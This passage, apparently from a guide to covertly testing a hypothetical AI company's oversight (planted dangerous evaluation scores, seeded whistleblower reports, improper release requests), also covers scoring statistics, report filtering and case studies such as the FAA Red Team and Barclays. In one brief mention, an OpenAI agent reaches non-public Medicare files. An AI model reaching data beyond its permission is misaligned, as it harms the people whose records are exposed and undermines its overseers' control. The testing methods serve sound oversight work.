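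| Later events go better than earlier ones | Staff lose three of the first six scores and none of the last six | Luck, or staff noticed their own mistakes |
| Invented items travel faster than real ones | The officer hears within an hour instead of the usual day | The invented scores were more alarming |
| Preparation before the event | Someone searches for a score that the testers have not yet planted | Routine work on the same model |
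| Knowledge that the item did not supply | A case handler mentions a concern before it arrives | A real employee has raised the same concern |

None of these is proof. If one result in five gets lost, as assumed earlier, all 12 scores will arrive about 7% of the time. If staff lose three of the 12, and each score is equally likely to be lost, the chance that all three are in the first half is 20 in 220, or about 9%. Either pattern justifies checking who opened the plan and when, but not accusing anyone. Search logs are better evidence, because chance can't explain why someone searched for a score that did not yet exist.

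Once the control team confirms a leak, it should find out when the leak happened and who could have heard about the test. It can keep results from before that date, but it should void later tests involving anyone who may have known and replace them with tests in a different form. If the team can't date the leak, it should treat every pass as doubtful. Failures still count, because the staff involved failed whether or not someone had warned them.

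## Testing reporting channels and escalation

A fake hotline report is easier to pass off as real than a fake evaluation score, because case handlers expect anonymous messages. It can also do more harm, since it may lead to an investigation of an innocent person or take a handler's time away from someone with a real concern, whereas a fake score misleads a few engineers about a model.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists questions for prosecutors deciding whether to charge a company and how heavily to fine it. One is whether the company periodically tests its hotline, "for example by tracking a report from start to finish". A company could track a real report, but with a seeded one the testers know exactly what the sender wrote, so they can tell if someone along the way has dropped the worst part. However, they have to withdraw a seeded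 report before a full investigation, so they learn less about how well the company establishes the facts.

### Four invented questions for 250 companies

In 2017, Soltes tested the hotlines of nearly 250 large US companies by sending them four invented inquiries in random order over two months (*The Difficulty of Being Good*, 2018). In one, the sender asked whether a city council member could use the company's parking lot for his child's school, given that he might later vote on the company's zoning. The others concerned delayed invoices, a colleague photographed at a neo-Nazi rally, and a manager who gave a client's account to staff who drank with the client.

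Soltes also rang the telephone lines and followed the web links. At a fifth of the companies he met at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected line, an email that bounced, or a link that led to the company's home page. At one company, the employee who answered told him he had the wrong number. She then used caller ID to ring him back and offer to take his report, which was supposed to be anonymous. Another company accepted anonymous emails only from accounts that it owned and could identify. Soltes thinks it plausible that many of these channels once worked but nobody maintained them.

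The companies did better once a message arrived. More than 90% sent a non-automated reply within two weeks, and Soltes concludes that critics exaggerate when they say that companies routinely ignore their hotlines. The journal version, *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), puts the share that did not reply in time at about 10%.

A prompt reply could still be a poor one. When asked about the parking lot, 46 companies gave a definite answer without asking for more details, and they split almost evenly between yes and no. Two companies referred the employee worried about the invoices to human resources, although the matter might have been accounting fraud. Testers should therefore write down what an adequate answer would contain before they send the question.

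The study covers large companies, which probably have better hotlines than small ones, and it mostly stops at the first reply, after which a company may still do nothing. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. The manager wrote that before 2014 nobody adequately investigated the actionable ones. At least seven calls over two years had pointed to one theft scheme, which cost ADT over $100,000. He thought a proper investigation of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

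### One report from start to finish

Suppose a seeded report at the example company alleges that the head of research told a team to omit a failed safety evaluation from a summary for the release committee. He has agreed to let the testers name him. The people being tested are those who handle the report.

| Point | What to measure | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Whether the saved record matches what the sender wrote or said | The record says only "complaint about management" |
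| Acknowledgement | Time until an automatic notice, and until a person responds | The sender gets a case number and nothing else |
| Confidentiality | Whether anyone asks for, records or passes on details that could identify the sender | The case file contains her telephone number |
| Readers | Everyone who opened the record, when, and for what reason | The head of research's assistant has read it |
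| Independence | Who assigned the case, who received it, and whom each of them reports to | The investigator works for the head of research |
| Decision | What the handler decided, when, and on what grounds | She closes the case because the sender is anonymous |
| Reply | Whether the sender can collect an answer that deals with the concern | "We have reviewed your submission" |

The telephone line needs the closest check that reports are received accurately. Soltes had planned to test telephone hotlines too, but his pilot showed that the quality of a report depended heavily on who took it down. Some operators would have needed more than half an hour of correction per call, so he sent his inquiries online instead. That suited his comparison of companies, but the example company wants to know what its operators leave out or get wrong. Its testers should read from a script, record the call where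 the law allows, and compare what they said with the saved report line by line.

The testers can usually get the list of people who opened a report from the hotline's own logs. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, a study of US public companies, used such records to measure how often managers opened reports, how long reviews took and how they ended. A long list of readers is not always a fault, since a complicated case may need a lawyer and an engineer. The testers should wait until the test is over to ask each reader why they opened the report.

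An investigator's independence depends on more than her job title. The Justice Department's guidance has prosecutors ask who chooses the investigator, because even an honest investigator may depend on the person who gave her the case. If the example company's hotline software assigns research complaints to the research department's compliance partner, and the head of research approves that partner's bonus, the partner is not independent.

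The handler's decision may depend on whether the sender gave a name. *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (University of New Hampshire, 2010) describes a study of audit committee members, the directors who oversee a company's accounts. These directors found anonymous allegations less credible than named ones. They often chose not to investigate an anonymous allegation even when it described a very serious threat to the company's financial reporting, but committed significant resources to an identical allegation from a named person. The gap was widest when the allegation threatened the directors' own reputations.

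The example company can test for the same bias by sending a concern anonymously and then, some weeks later, having a cooperating employee raise an equivalent one under her own name. This test matters especially if the company has promised equal treatment, as one company in Soltes's sample did. A named report is easier to investigate because the handler can call the sender with questions, so some difference in speed is reasonable. Investigating the named report but closing the anonymous one unread is much harder to justify.

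If the handler believes the allegation, she also has to escalate it before the launch. The testers should record when the concern reached someone who could hold back the release, and whether that person learned that the evaluation had failed or only that there was "a question about documentation". If the usual route upward runs through the head of research, she needs one that bypasses him.

The last step is the reply to the sender, which can't always be complete. Several companies told Soltes that they would not disclose what they had done about another employee, and the example company's testers should accept that limit. In an adequate reply, the company might tell the sender that an independent person had checked the summary against the evaluation results, whether the company had corrected the summary, and how to object. The sender can judge that reply without knowing whether the company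 penalized anyone.

### Test calls to the Veterans Crisis Line

Some parts of a channel, such as wait times, are simple enough to measure with statistics. In July and August 2015, GAO covertly tested the Veterans Crisis Line, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs for veterans in emotional crisis. GAO's *Veterans Crisis Line* (2016) explains that investigators called in ten-minute slots chosen at random from those two months, including nights, so that their waits would represent those of all callers. They called from 20 numbers with random area codes so that caller ID would not identify them. Two analysts independently timed each recording.

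From 119 completed calls, GAO estimated that the line's main centre answered 73% of calls within 30 seconds. VA's goal was 90%, and the margin of error, at most nine percentage points, was too small to explain the shortfall. However, GAO estimated that 99% of callers reached someone at the main centre or a backup centre within two minutes.

The investigators also sent 15 online chats, all of which were answered within a minute, and 14 text messages, four of which went unanswered. VA officials said they relied on the text service's provider to monitor it, and that the provider had reported no problems. The provider told GAO that nobody routinely tested the service. Fourteen messages are too few to estimate how many real ones went unanswered, but they were enough to reveal faults that VA had assumed did not exist because the provider had reported none.

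When GAO closed its recommendation, it recorded that VA had begun regular tests of its text, telephone and chat systems in July 2016. Task & Purpose later reported that responders answered 98% of more than 243,500 texts between fiscal years 2021 and 2024. That is encouraging, but VA made many other changes to the line, so these figures don't show how much the tests contributed.

GAO's test calls measured only how quickly someone answered. To judge the counselling, a tester would have had to pretend to be in crisis, possibly while a real caller waited. The text messages were simple greetings such as "Hello", which kept the deception small but may have led to slower replies, because VA staff reply first to messages that suggest a crisis.

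The investigators also found their own calls in the contractor's records and confirmed that the details matched. The example company should do the same check. If its testers send ten reports and the hotline's quarterly statistics include only eight of them, the board has reason to doubt the statistics on real reports too.

### Protecting people with real concerns

The testers must never open a real case, even to compare its handling with that of an invented one. The people who reported real cases expected only a few readers, not a red team. Real cases would be better evidence, but internal audit can review closed ones under its ordinary powers, without adding a secret group of readers.

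One person who operates the channel has to know about the test. She holds the ten case numbers and gives the testers only the logs for those cases. Before the testers submit each report, she checks whether a real case is open about the same person or team. If so, she asks them to choose a different subject without saying why. Without this check, a handler might merge the two cases, and the real complaint could look like another fake when the testers withdrew theirs. The operator is one more person who might leak the test, and her own work goes untested. These drawbacks are acceptable because without her the testers would have to search the whole system themselves.

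A cap on seeded reports limits the extra work for handlers. The crisis line received about 534,000 calls in fiscal year 2015, so GAO's test added about two calls a day to the nearly 1,500 it already received. An AI company's hotline receives far fewer reports. If the example company's handlers receive 50 real reports in a typical quarter, ten seeded ones add a fifth to their work. If the seeded reports are sent once a week, up to five would be open at once. The operator should be able to delay the next one if real reports are waiting longer than usual.

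The control team has to withdraw a test report before an investigator confronts the person named, questions witnesses, searches messages or writes anything in a personnel file. Although the head of research has consented to being named in a report, his colleagues have not agreed to interviews about him, and some may remember the accusation better than the correction. After withdrawal, the operator marks the record as a test, removes it from the statistics and checks that nobody has kept a copy.

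Soltes avoided much of this risk by asking questions instead of making accusations. His university's lawyers worried that a company might spend money investigating a falsehood and then claim damages. He therefore wrote about conduct that might become wrong, used words such as "suppose", and sent nothing more when a company asked for details. The university's research ethics board decided that the study did not involve human subjects because the inquiries went to firms rather than people. A company that tests its own staff should not use that argument, since an employee had to read and answer each inquiry.

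The example company could word most of its ten reports as questions and make accusations only in the few where the person named has agreed to it. Handlers may treat a question less urgently than an allegation, so the testers should assess the two groups separately. They should also avoid making the reports too neat. Compliance officers told Soltes that his first drafts were more precise and better formatted than real reports, and he rewrote them to sound more casual.

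### The anonymous letters at Barclays

A reporting channel that works for ordinary complaints may fail when a powerful person wants to know who complained. In June 2016 a director of the British bank Barclays received an anonymous letter, apparently from a shareholder. It raised concerns about a senior recruit, how the bank had hired him, and how the chief executive, Jes Staley, had dealt with those concerns at a previous employer. A similar letter followed on 24 June, apparently from an employee.

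The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, described what happened next in its *Final Notice* (2018). On 28 June Staley told the bank's security department to try to identify the author of the first letter. The next day, senior colleagues, including some from the compliance department, advised him not to. He accepted their advice, and security stopped. On 8 July compliance told him that the allegations about the hiring process appeared to be unsubstantiated and that it expected to finish its investigation soon. He took this to mean that the bank no longer regarded the letter as whistleblowing. Without checking this or telling compliance his plan, he ordered security to resume the search, and it did.

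Barclays had a sound policy against this, which allowed staff to unmask an anonymous whistleblower only if the whistleblowing team found the allegations both false and malicious. In practice, compliance made that decision. Staley was sure the letter was malicious, but he was also one of its subjects. He thought the policy did not cover the letter because its author did not claim to be an employee. Compliance was more cautious and treated internal and external reports alike, partly because it is hard to tell where an anonymous letter comes from.

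The PRA fined Staley £321,230 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), another regulator, also fined him, and it put the total at £642,430. The Law Gazette reported that neither regulator fined the bank. Both required it to report to them every year on allegations against senior managers and on any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Senior people at the bank also had to vouch personally for its whistleblowing systems. The Bank of England described these requirements, which ran to the end of 2020, as the first of their kind.

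The rule at Barclays held on 29 June and failed less than two weeks later, when the same man returned with a reason that he apparently believed. A test with a single improper request would have given the bank a pass. The example company could run a longer one, separately from its first 14 weeks of testing:

1. The testers post an anonymous letter to a director, criticising how the company hired a senior executive. The executive has agreed to take part. The sender does not claim to be an employee.
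2. The executive asks the security department to find out who wrote it, because he thinks a competitor is trying to damage the company.
3. If security refuses, he returns ten days later and says that compliance has finished with the letter.

The company passes if the director sends the letter to compliance, security refuses to search without written confirmation from compliance, and compliance reports both requests to someone the executive does not control. It fails if anyone starts to look for the author. The control team should step in at that moment, because even a search for an imaginary author would go through real people's messages.

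The test shows whether people who depend on the executive would help him break the rule, so the choice of executive matters. Security staff might easily refuse the head of marketing but still obey the chief executive. If the chief executive won't take part, the report should name the most senior person whose request they refused.

### Duties to people outside

Testers can score a channel against laws and published policies, but they must first work out whom each one protects and what it covers. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to let employees submit concerns confidentially and anonymously, but only concerns about questionable accounting and auditing. Soltes thinks the company with caller ID and the one that demanded company email accounts both broke that duty. An engineer who reports a dangerous model through the same hotline may be relying only on her employer's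 promise.

A broader rule applied to British banks from September 2016. Under it, "any person", including an outsider, could be a whistleblower and could report anything likely to harm the firm's reputation or finances. A test of that rule would need at least one planted report from someone with no connection to the bank.

Where a company's policy promises more than the law requires, each promise needs its own test. Anthropic, for example, has published three separate reporting routes for employees, so testing only one would leave two unchecked. The testers could also send a concern by the wrong route and see whether anyone forwards it. They can read the policy for wording that discourages reports. Soltes found that 13% of the companies in his sample explicitly discouraged anonymity, and that companies with more regulatory violations in the previous three years were more likely to do so.

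Duties to notify a government or the public usually come with a deadline, and testers have to know when the notification period starts. In a 2026 incident in Australia, an agent built by OpenAI reached non-public files on 18 June in a case involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September. That was 12 weeks after the event, but between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI learned of it.

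If a deadline ran only from discovery, the six weeks or more before OpenAI knew would not count against it. That is fair to a company that looks hard and finds nothing, but it also favours one that doesn't look. The delay after discovery is a separate fault with different causes. Engineers may have needed time to confirm what the agent had done, lawyers may have disagreed about whether to notify, or the person who knew may not have told anyone with the power to notify. The dates alone don't show which of these explanations is right.

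A seeded incident at the example company can show where reporting is delayed. The testers record when the invented breach is supposed to have happened, when an employee first noticed it, when she told the legal department, and when a lawyer had a draft notice accurate enough to send. The control team stops the exercise at that point, before the notice is sent. If the draft takes 20 days and the legal department had the facts on day two, the company should look for the cause of the delay in the legal department.

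## Scoring the results

One successful attack proves that somebody can defeat an oversight arrangement, but it doesn't show how often that would happen. To estimate a failure rate, testers need repeated trials that resemble the cases the institution faces.

Testers who pick an attack because it will probably work can't get that estimate from it. Suppose that one of the example company's four deployment groups obeys every improper release request and the other three refuse them all. If testers hear about the weak group and send it all eight requests, they will succeed eight times. If they send two requests to each group instead, they will succeed twice, or 25% of the time. Both approaches find the same fault, but only the 25% rate describes the deployment staff as a whole.

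GAO picked its three medical review boards for their light paperwork, not at random. Even in a random sample, one approval out of three would be consistent with a failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. GAO's randomly timed calls to the Veterans Crisis Line gave a much more reliable estimate.

### What a clean record can support

Suppose the example company sends 20 invented concerns and staff handle all 20 correctly. If staff mishandle one concern in 20 on average, the chance of a clean record is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the company could easily have been lucky. If they mishandle 14%, the chance is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. Statisticians call 14% the one-sided 95% upper limit, because any higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The limit does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 14%, because that chance also depends on what the company knew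 beforehand.

For *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). When the defenders never succeed, the same formula gives the upper limit on their success rate. In 1996 a US government red team sent 31 suitcases with simulated explosives through baggage screening in Frankfurt without a single detection, according to the Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers. The screeners' true detection rate could still have been as high as about 9%, or one such bag in 11.

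With more than 30 trials, dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut to surgeons, who might otherwise take an observed complication rate of zero as the true rate. Software can give a slightly different figure. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains that its program allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end of an interval, even when the rate can't go below zero. For 20 passes out of 20, that method raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 14% to 17%, so a report should state which method it uses.

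A board might instead want 95% confidence that its arrangement works at least 95% of the time. It then needs 59 trials without a failure, the smallest number n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 5%. If staff fail once, it needs 93 trials in all. To support 99% reliability with the same confidence, it needs 299 trials without a failure. The example company's hotline receives about 50 real reports in a quarter and could hardly absorb that many invented ones. A small covert test can therefore reveal a poor arrangement but not confirm a highly reliable one.

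This arithmetic assumes the trials are comparable and independent. In Frankfurt the testers paused after 13 suitcases to let the airlines improve, then sent 18 more. An analyst who thought the airlines might have changed something would use only the 18, which raises the upper limit to 15%.

Independence matters just as much for the example company's planted scores. If all 12 arrived and each was an independent trial, the upper limit on the loss rate would be 22%. If each evaluation team's three scores always arrived or went missing together, the company would have only four trials, and the limit would be 53%. The right limit is probably between these two, so the company should give its board both figures.

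Past results can sometimes show whether failures are concentrated in a few places. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) describes 95 unannounced drills at 49 New York hospitals. In each drill, an actor came to the emergency department with signs of measles or of MERS, a dangerous respiratory infection, and the hospital passed if staff masked and isolated the actor. Staff failed 22% of the drills. With about two drills per hospital, 39% of hospitals (1 − 0.78²) should have failed at least once if failures were independent. 19 of the 49 did, which is also 39%. The failures were therefore not concentrated in a few bad hospitals, but a company with four teams can't assume that its own failures would be spread out in the same way.

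### The airport checkpoint tests of 2015

Fishel, Thomas and colleagues reported for ABC News in June 2015 that airport screeners had failed 67 of 70 covert tests (*Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). Testers working for the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints. Government officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*.

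If the 70 tests were independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 88% to 99%, so bad luck is very unlikely to explain the high failure rate. If the true rate were at the lower end of that interval, 67 or more tests would fail only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, 67 or fewer would fail only 2.5% of the time.

Unusually skilled testers can't explain the figure either. The inspector general told a Senate hearing that the testers were ordinary auditors, although Homeland Security officials had implied that they were trained in getting around security (The Washington Times, 2015). In *TSA*, his statement to a House committee that November, Roth (2015) said the auditors had tested eight airports of different sizes, including some with private screeners, and found consistent results at every one. The figure therefore didn't come from one bad airport. However, early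 news reports mentioned dozens of airports, and TSA classifies the detailed results, so outsiders can't check how the 70 tests were spread among airports or how well the testers hid each item.

Even an accurate failure rate would apply only to people who try to smuggle something past a checkpoint, not to a passenger who forgets a knife in her bag. The overall rate also doesn't show what to repair. Roth said that the auditors tested the checkpoint as a whole and found failures in technology, in procedures and by staff. An institution has to score each step separately to choose among repairs.

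### The example company's scores

Suppose the example company finishes its 14 weeks with these results. Engineers recorded 11 of the 12 planted scores as breaches. Eight reached the safety officer within 24 hours, and five of those eight reached every member of the risk committee within 72 hours. Deployment staff obeyed three of the eight improper release requests. Case handlers properly answered six of the ten seeded reports within 30 days.

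| What should have happened | Cases that got this far | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer records the score as a breach | 12 | 1 | 8% | 0.2% to 38% |
| The recorded score reaches the officer in time | 11 | 3 | 27% | 6% to 61% |
| The score goes from the officer to the whole committee in time | 8 | 3 | 38% | 9% to 76% |
| All three steps together | 12 | 7 | 58% | 28% to 85% |
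| Staff refuse an improper release | 8 | 3 | 38% | 9% to 76% |
| A report gets a proper answer in time | 10 | 4 | 40% | 12% to 74% |

The intervals are wide, but even at the low end, more than a quarter of dangerous results like these would fail to reach the committee in the way the policy promises. That is enough for the board to know, without a larger test, that the promise is false.

Three of the eleven recorded scores stalled on the way to the officer, and three of the remaining eight stalled between the officer and the committee, so the last step lost the larger share. Fully repairing that step would have brought eight scores to the committee in time instead of five. Fully repairing the earlier step would have brought about seven, assuming the officer still passed on five-eighths of the scores. A company that can repair only one step this month should therefore start with the last.

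The evidence for that order is weak, because the intervals for the two steps almost completely overlap and another 12 scores could easily reverse it. The logs may be better evidence than the percentages. If the officer sent all three late because nobody can reach the committee at weekends, even one of those cases is enough to prove that the company has a design fault.

The overall figure also depends on when the testers planted the scores. Suppose the committee heard in time about three of the four midweek scores, one of the four from late on a Friday and one of the four from the week before a launch. If 80% of real dangerous results appear midweek and 10% at each of the other times, the estimated success rate, weighted by timing, is 0.8 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% + 0.1 × 25%, or 65%. The unweighted rate is 42%. The weighted figure is a better guide to a typical result, but the board should also see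 the 25% for the week before a launch, when a lost warning could do the most damage. These estimates are rough because each group has only four scores.

### Late warnings and false ones

Average times can make slow reporting look fast if they leave out the warnings that never arrived. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) describes 73 drills in New York, New Jersey and the US Virgin Islands between January and June 2026. Actors posed as patients with symptoms of bird flu, and staff were meant to isolate them within ten minutes. Staff isolated the actor in 52 drills, after a median of 11 minutes. They met the target in 25 drills, which is 48% of those 52 but only 34% of all 73. If the 21 drills without isolation count as slower than the rest, the median becomes the 37th fastest time, which is between 11 and 19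 minutes.

Suppose the eight planted scores that reached the example company's officer in time took 2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 14, 20 and 23 hours. Their median is 7.5 hours. If the company counts the other four as later than 24 hours, the median for all 12 is 17 hours. For the committee, which heard of only five in time, the median is more than 72 hours, and the company can't calculate it exactly without waiting for the rest.

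The company should also count only what people did. In the bird flu drills, Kyaw and colleagues counted staff as having alerted the infection control team if they had done so or planned to, and 40 of the 73 drills met that standard. That may be the best measure available when a drill ends before staff make the call, but the example company can wait to see whether the engineer sends the email.

A test that contains only realistic dangers can't measure false alarms. Every actor in the hospital drills had a suspicious story, so a hospital that masked and isolated everyone with a cough would have passed. An engineer who forwards every evaluation result to the safety officer would also score 12 out of 12, but the officer might stop reading them.

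Even a false alarm rate of a few per hundred results can produce more false warnings than real ones. Suppose the company's teams produce 1,000 results in a quarter, of which ten are over the limit. Staff escalate eight of those ten and, to be safe, 5% of the 990 harmless results. The officer receives about 58 warnings, roughly 50 of them false. The company can measure false alarms by counting how many of its hundreds of real harmless results were reported as breaches, so it doesn't need to plant scores just below the limit. It can also check how often deployment staff held up a release that the officer had already signed.

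### How the design changes the score

A 1966 hospital experiment closely resembles the example company's release requests. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug whose label set a daily maximum of 10 mg, and promised to sign the authorisation when he arrived in about ten minutes. Hospital rules did not allow medication orders by telephone. Twenty-one nurses began to obey. The drug was a placebo, and a hidden observer stopped the nurses before any patient received it.

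In 1977 Rank and Jacobson tried a similar order on 18 nurses, and only two prepared to give the overdose. This time the caller used the name of a doctor the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, which they also knew, and they could consult colleagues.

The 95% interval for the obedience rate is 77% to nearly 100% in the original experiment and 1% to 35% in the repeat, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even though both samples were small. But Rank and Jacobson changed three conditions at once, so their result doesn't show which of the changes protected patients. Neither experiment shows how often nurses in general obey dangerous orders.

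Similarly, the company's result, in which staff obeyed three of eight requests, applies only when staff know the manager, understand the request and can ask somebody else. The number might have been much higher if he had approached engineers working alone at night. To find out which condition matters, the testers would have to change one at a time. They have already varied the manager's excuse. Suppose staff obeyed one of the four requests that mentioned a waiting partner and two of the four that claimed the officer had agreed by telephone. That difference is far too small to show that the telephone excuse works better.

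Two people can also fail the same test for different reasons. The researchers interviewed the 21 nurses who had begun to obey. About half said they had not noticed the overdose, and the rest had assumed a doctor's dose must be safe. A clearer label might help a nurse who overlooked the dose, but one who trusted the doctor needs support for questioning him. The company's testers should therefore ask each engineer who started a release whether she knew the signature was missing.

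The hospital researchers also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses elsewhere, and 31 said they would refuse. Most were students, and none had a doctor on the phone, so Simply Psychology cautions against treating the difference between what they said and what the nurses in the experiment did as a precise measurement. The difference is still a good reason not to record answers from a tabletop exercise as passes.

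A pass rate can depend as much on the definition of a pass as on what staff do. In the 73 bird flu drills, staff masked 60 actors, isolated 52 and did both for 44. A pass required both, so the official pass rate was 60%. If either had been enough, 68 drills would have passed, or 93%. Ali and Williams (2019), in *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases*, report 49 passes out of 50 at community health centres in New York City. Staff there passed if they either masked the patient or referred them to the medical team because of concern about infection. The health centres may have been excellent, but the easier standard probably explains some of their score.

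A harder scenario can look like a decline in performance. Emergency departments passed 78% of the measles and MERS drills in 2015 and 2016, but only 55% of the bird flu drills ten years later. In the earlier drills, actors played patients who had recently travelled abroad, and staff who asked about travel passed far more often than those who didn't. The bird flu patient had not travelled but had handled a sick duck in Central Park. Staff asked about travel in 58 of the 73 bird flu drills, but at triage they asked about sick animals in only seven. The set of hospitals had also changed, so the pass rates do not show that emergency departments got worse.

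The choice of testers can also make a test easier. Before 2001, local staff of the Federal Aviation Administration put mock explosives in uncluttered bags, where X-ray operators could easily see them. The agency's Red Team hid them among other objects, as a terrorist might, according to the Office of Special Counsel. TSA officials later found that screeners at 40 airports did worse when outside contractors ran the tests than when local TSA staff did. According to GAO's account of this finding, which Zenko quotes in *How Not to Red Team*, the earlier pass rates had probably been too high. Some airports had trouble finding testers the screeners would not recognise.

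A pass rate should therefore appear beside a description of the test that covers how obvious the problem was, what the adversary did to hide it, what staff knew in advance, who ran the test and what counted as a pass. The example company could tell its board, "Five of 12 invented scores, all far above the limit, reached the whole risk committee within 72 hours. Staff had no warning of the test, and nobody tried to hide the scores." Seven clear warnings failed to arrive on time even though nobody tried to stop them, but a board that reads only "42% effective" might assume that the testers had interfered.

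## Reporting findings without filtering

The example company's testers know that only five of 12 dangerous scores reached the whole risk committee in time. Their report to the board may first pass through people it embarrasses, and the problems that kept the other seven scores from the committee may well affect the report too. Filtering is any change, delay, restriction or loss of a finding between the testers and the people who should act on it.

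### Seven ways to lose a finding

| Form of filtering | How it could happen at the example company | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowed scope | An executive strikes the eight release requests from the test plan | The signed plan and the final report cover different events |
| Softened wording | "Seven of 12 warnings arrived late or never" becomes "scope to improve timeliness" | The summary contains no numbers |
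| Delay | The legal department keeps the draft until after a launch | A long gap between the first draft and delivery |
| Secrecy marking | Only three executives may read the report | The people who must repair the fault are not on the list |
| Redaction | Somebody blacks out the finding about the hotline | Gaps with no stated reason |
| Wrong office | The report goes to the head of deployment, who has no power over the committee | The recipient cannot order the repair |
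| Testers' caution | The outside firm leaves out an awkward finding because it wants more work | The log records an event that the report omits |

Most of these kinds of filtering can happen without bad faith. A lawyer may hold up a draft because she has 20 others to read, and an editor may remove a number because he thinks it will confuse the directors.

An institution can narrow a test's scope by restricting what testers may look at, as well as through the plan. In a letter to Congress on 2 March 2026 (attached to Peters, 2026), Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), complained of 11 cases in which the department had denied his staff access to records. In one, TSA gave his auditors extracts from the database it uses to check passengers against watchlists, but would not let them into the database itself. They could not confirm that the extracts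 were accurate, so any finding would have depended on what TSA had chosen to hand over.

Redaction and delay often go together. In October 2014, DHS officials told John Roth, then the inspector general, to black out parts of his audit of computer security at New York's JFK airport. He objected twice. According to Nextgov's *TSA and Inspectors Tussle Over Redactions in JFK Tech Audit* (2015), the dispute delayed the report by two months. He published it with the redactions but still called for TSA to lift them. Most of the faults the audit found concerned poor conditions in computer rooms and missing fire protection.

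The testers' own caution leaves the least trace, because the findings they withhold are never written down. *Organization Matters* found in interviews with generative-AI red-teamers that being brought in late sets unspoken limits on what they can challenge. A team brought in late can produce an honest report that contains only the findings it thought the company could tolerate. Interviews cannot show how many findings such teams withhold, because people may not notice or admit their own restraint. The commissioning body can reduce the problem by asking each tester privately, without the team's leader present, what they left out and why. It can also compare the report with the sealed log of test events, although the log will not show tests the team was too cautious to propose.

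### The FAA Red Team

After the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) promised a presidential commission and two congressional committees that his agency would improve airline security. The FAA set up its Red Team in 1990 to help keep that promise. The team had four to eight members at a time and tried to get mock bombs and weapons past security at airports in the United States and abroad. Under its charter, the team was to find out whether security requirements were "applied and effective under actual operating conditions".

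The team's manager, Leo Boivin, wrote that charter in 1994, four years after the team began work. It did not specify which tests to run, how to choose airports, what a report should contain or who should follow up on it.

Bogdan Dzakovic, an air marshal who joined the Red Team in 1995, came to believe that his managers were suppressing its results to protect the airlines. He took his allegations to the Office of Special Counsel, which had them investigated by the Secretary of Transportation, who assigned the investigation to his department's inspector general. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) found that the Red Team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence. After the team stopped operating in September 2001, the inspector general's testers found many of the same weaknesses.

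The FAA had the Red Team's reports, but several features of the agency made them difficult to use. One was that the Red Team's tests were much harder than those of the field offices, which supervised the airlines from day to day. The field offices had a legal reason to run easier tests. To fine an airline, the FAA had to judge its screeners by standard criteria that their employers knew in advance. The Red Team's realistic tests did not meet this requirement, so the agency considered their findings unsuitable for enforcement.

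The paperwork was also split among too many offices. The Red Team sent a written report on every mission to security headquarters, which passed summaries to the field offices. Headquarters also wrote letters of correction directly to the airlines, but it did not usually show those letters or the airlines' replies to the field offices, which were supposed to make sure that the airlines improved. The Red Team did not routinely see the letters either, and headquarters kept no record of whether anyone had fixed the faults.

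This confusion explains much of the argument over Frankfurt. Screeners there missed all 31 of the Red Team's suitcases, 13 before the pause and 18 after it. The team had planned to send 60, but Admiral Cathal Flynn, the FAA's head of aviation security, ended the project early. Dzakovic took this as evidence of a cover-up. In a speech in *The Paul Revere Forum*, he said that nobody had acted on the results and that the team had never gone back.

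The inspector general gave a different account, which the Office of Special Counsel summarised in its letter to the President. The FAA had expected the screeners to fail, because X-ray machines of that period produced poor black-and-white images. It had ordered the test to get figures that would persuade Congress to pay for better machines. Afterwards the FAA's regional manager and his inspectors trained the airlines' screeners with X-ray photographs of the bags they had missed. The manager also met a senior German official, and Germany agreed to add more layers of security, but nobody told the Red Team about any of this.

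Stopping at 31 suitcases rather than 60 made little difference to the measurement. Another 29 misses would only have lowered the upper limit on the screeners' detection rate from about 9% to about 5%, and both rates are very poor. It mattered more that nobody repeated the test after the training, because the FAA could not tell whether the screeners had learned anything. Dzakovic blamed inattentive operators rather than bad machines, and repeating the test on the same machines would have helped to settle that disagreement.

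The two sides also disputed a change in August 1999, when Boivin told the team to contact a local FAA security manager before testing CTX machines, which scan checked bags for explosives. He said he wanted to save money, because testers had been arriving to find machines out of order or without a trained operator. The local manager was not supposed to learn the exact date or time. Dzakovic said that on his next two trips, after giving notice, he saw every test item detected, and that when he stopped giving notice, detection returned to its usual low level.

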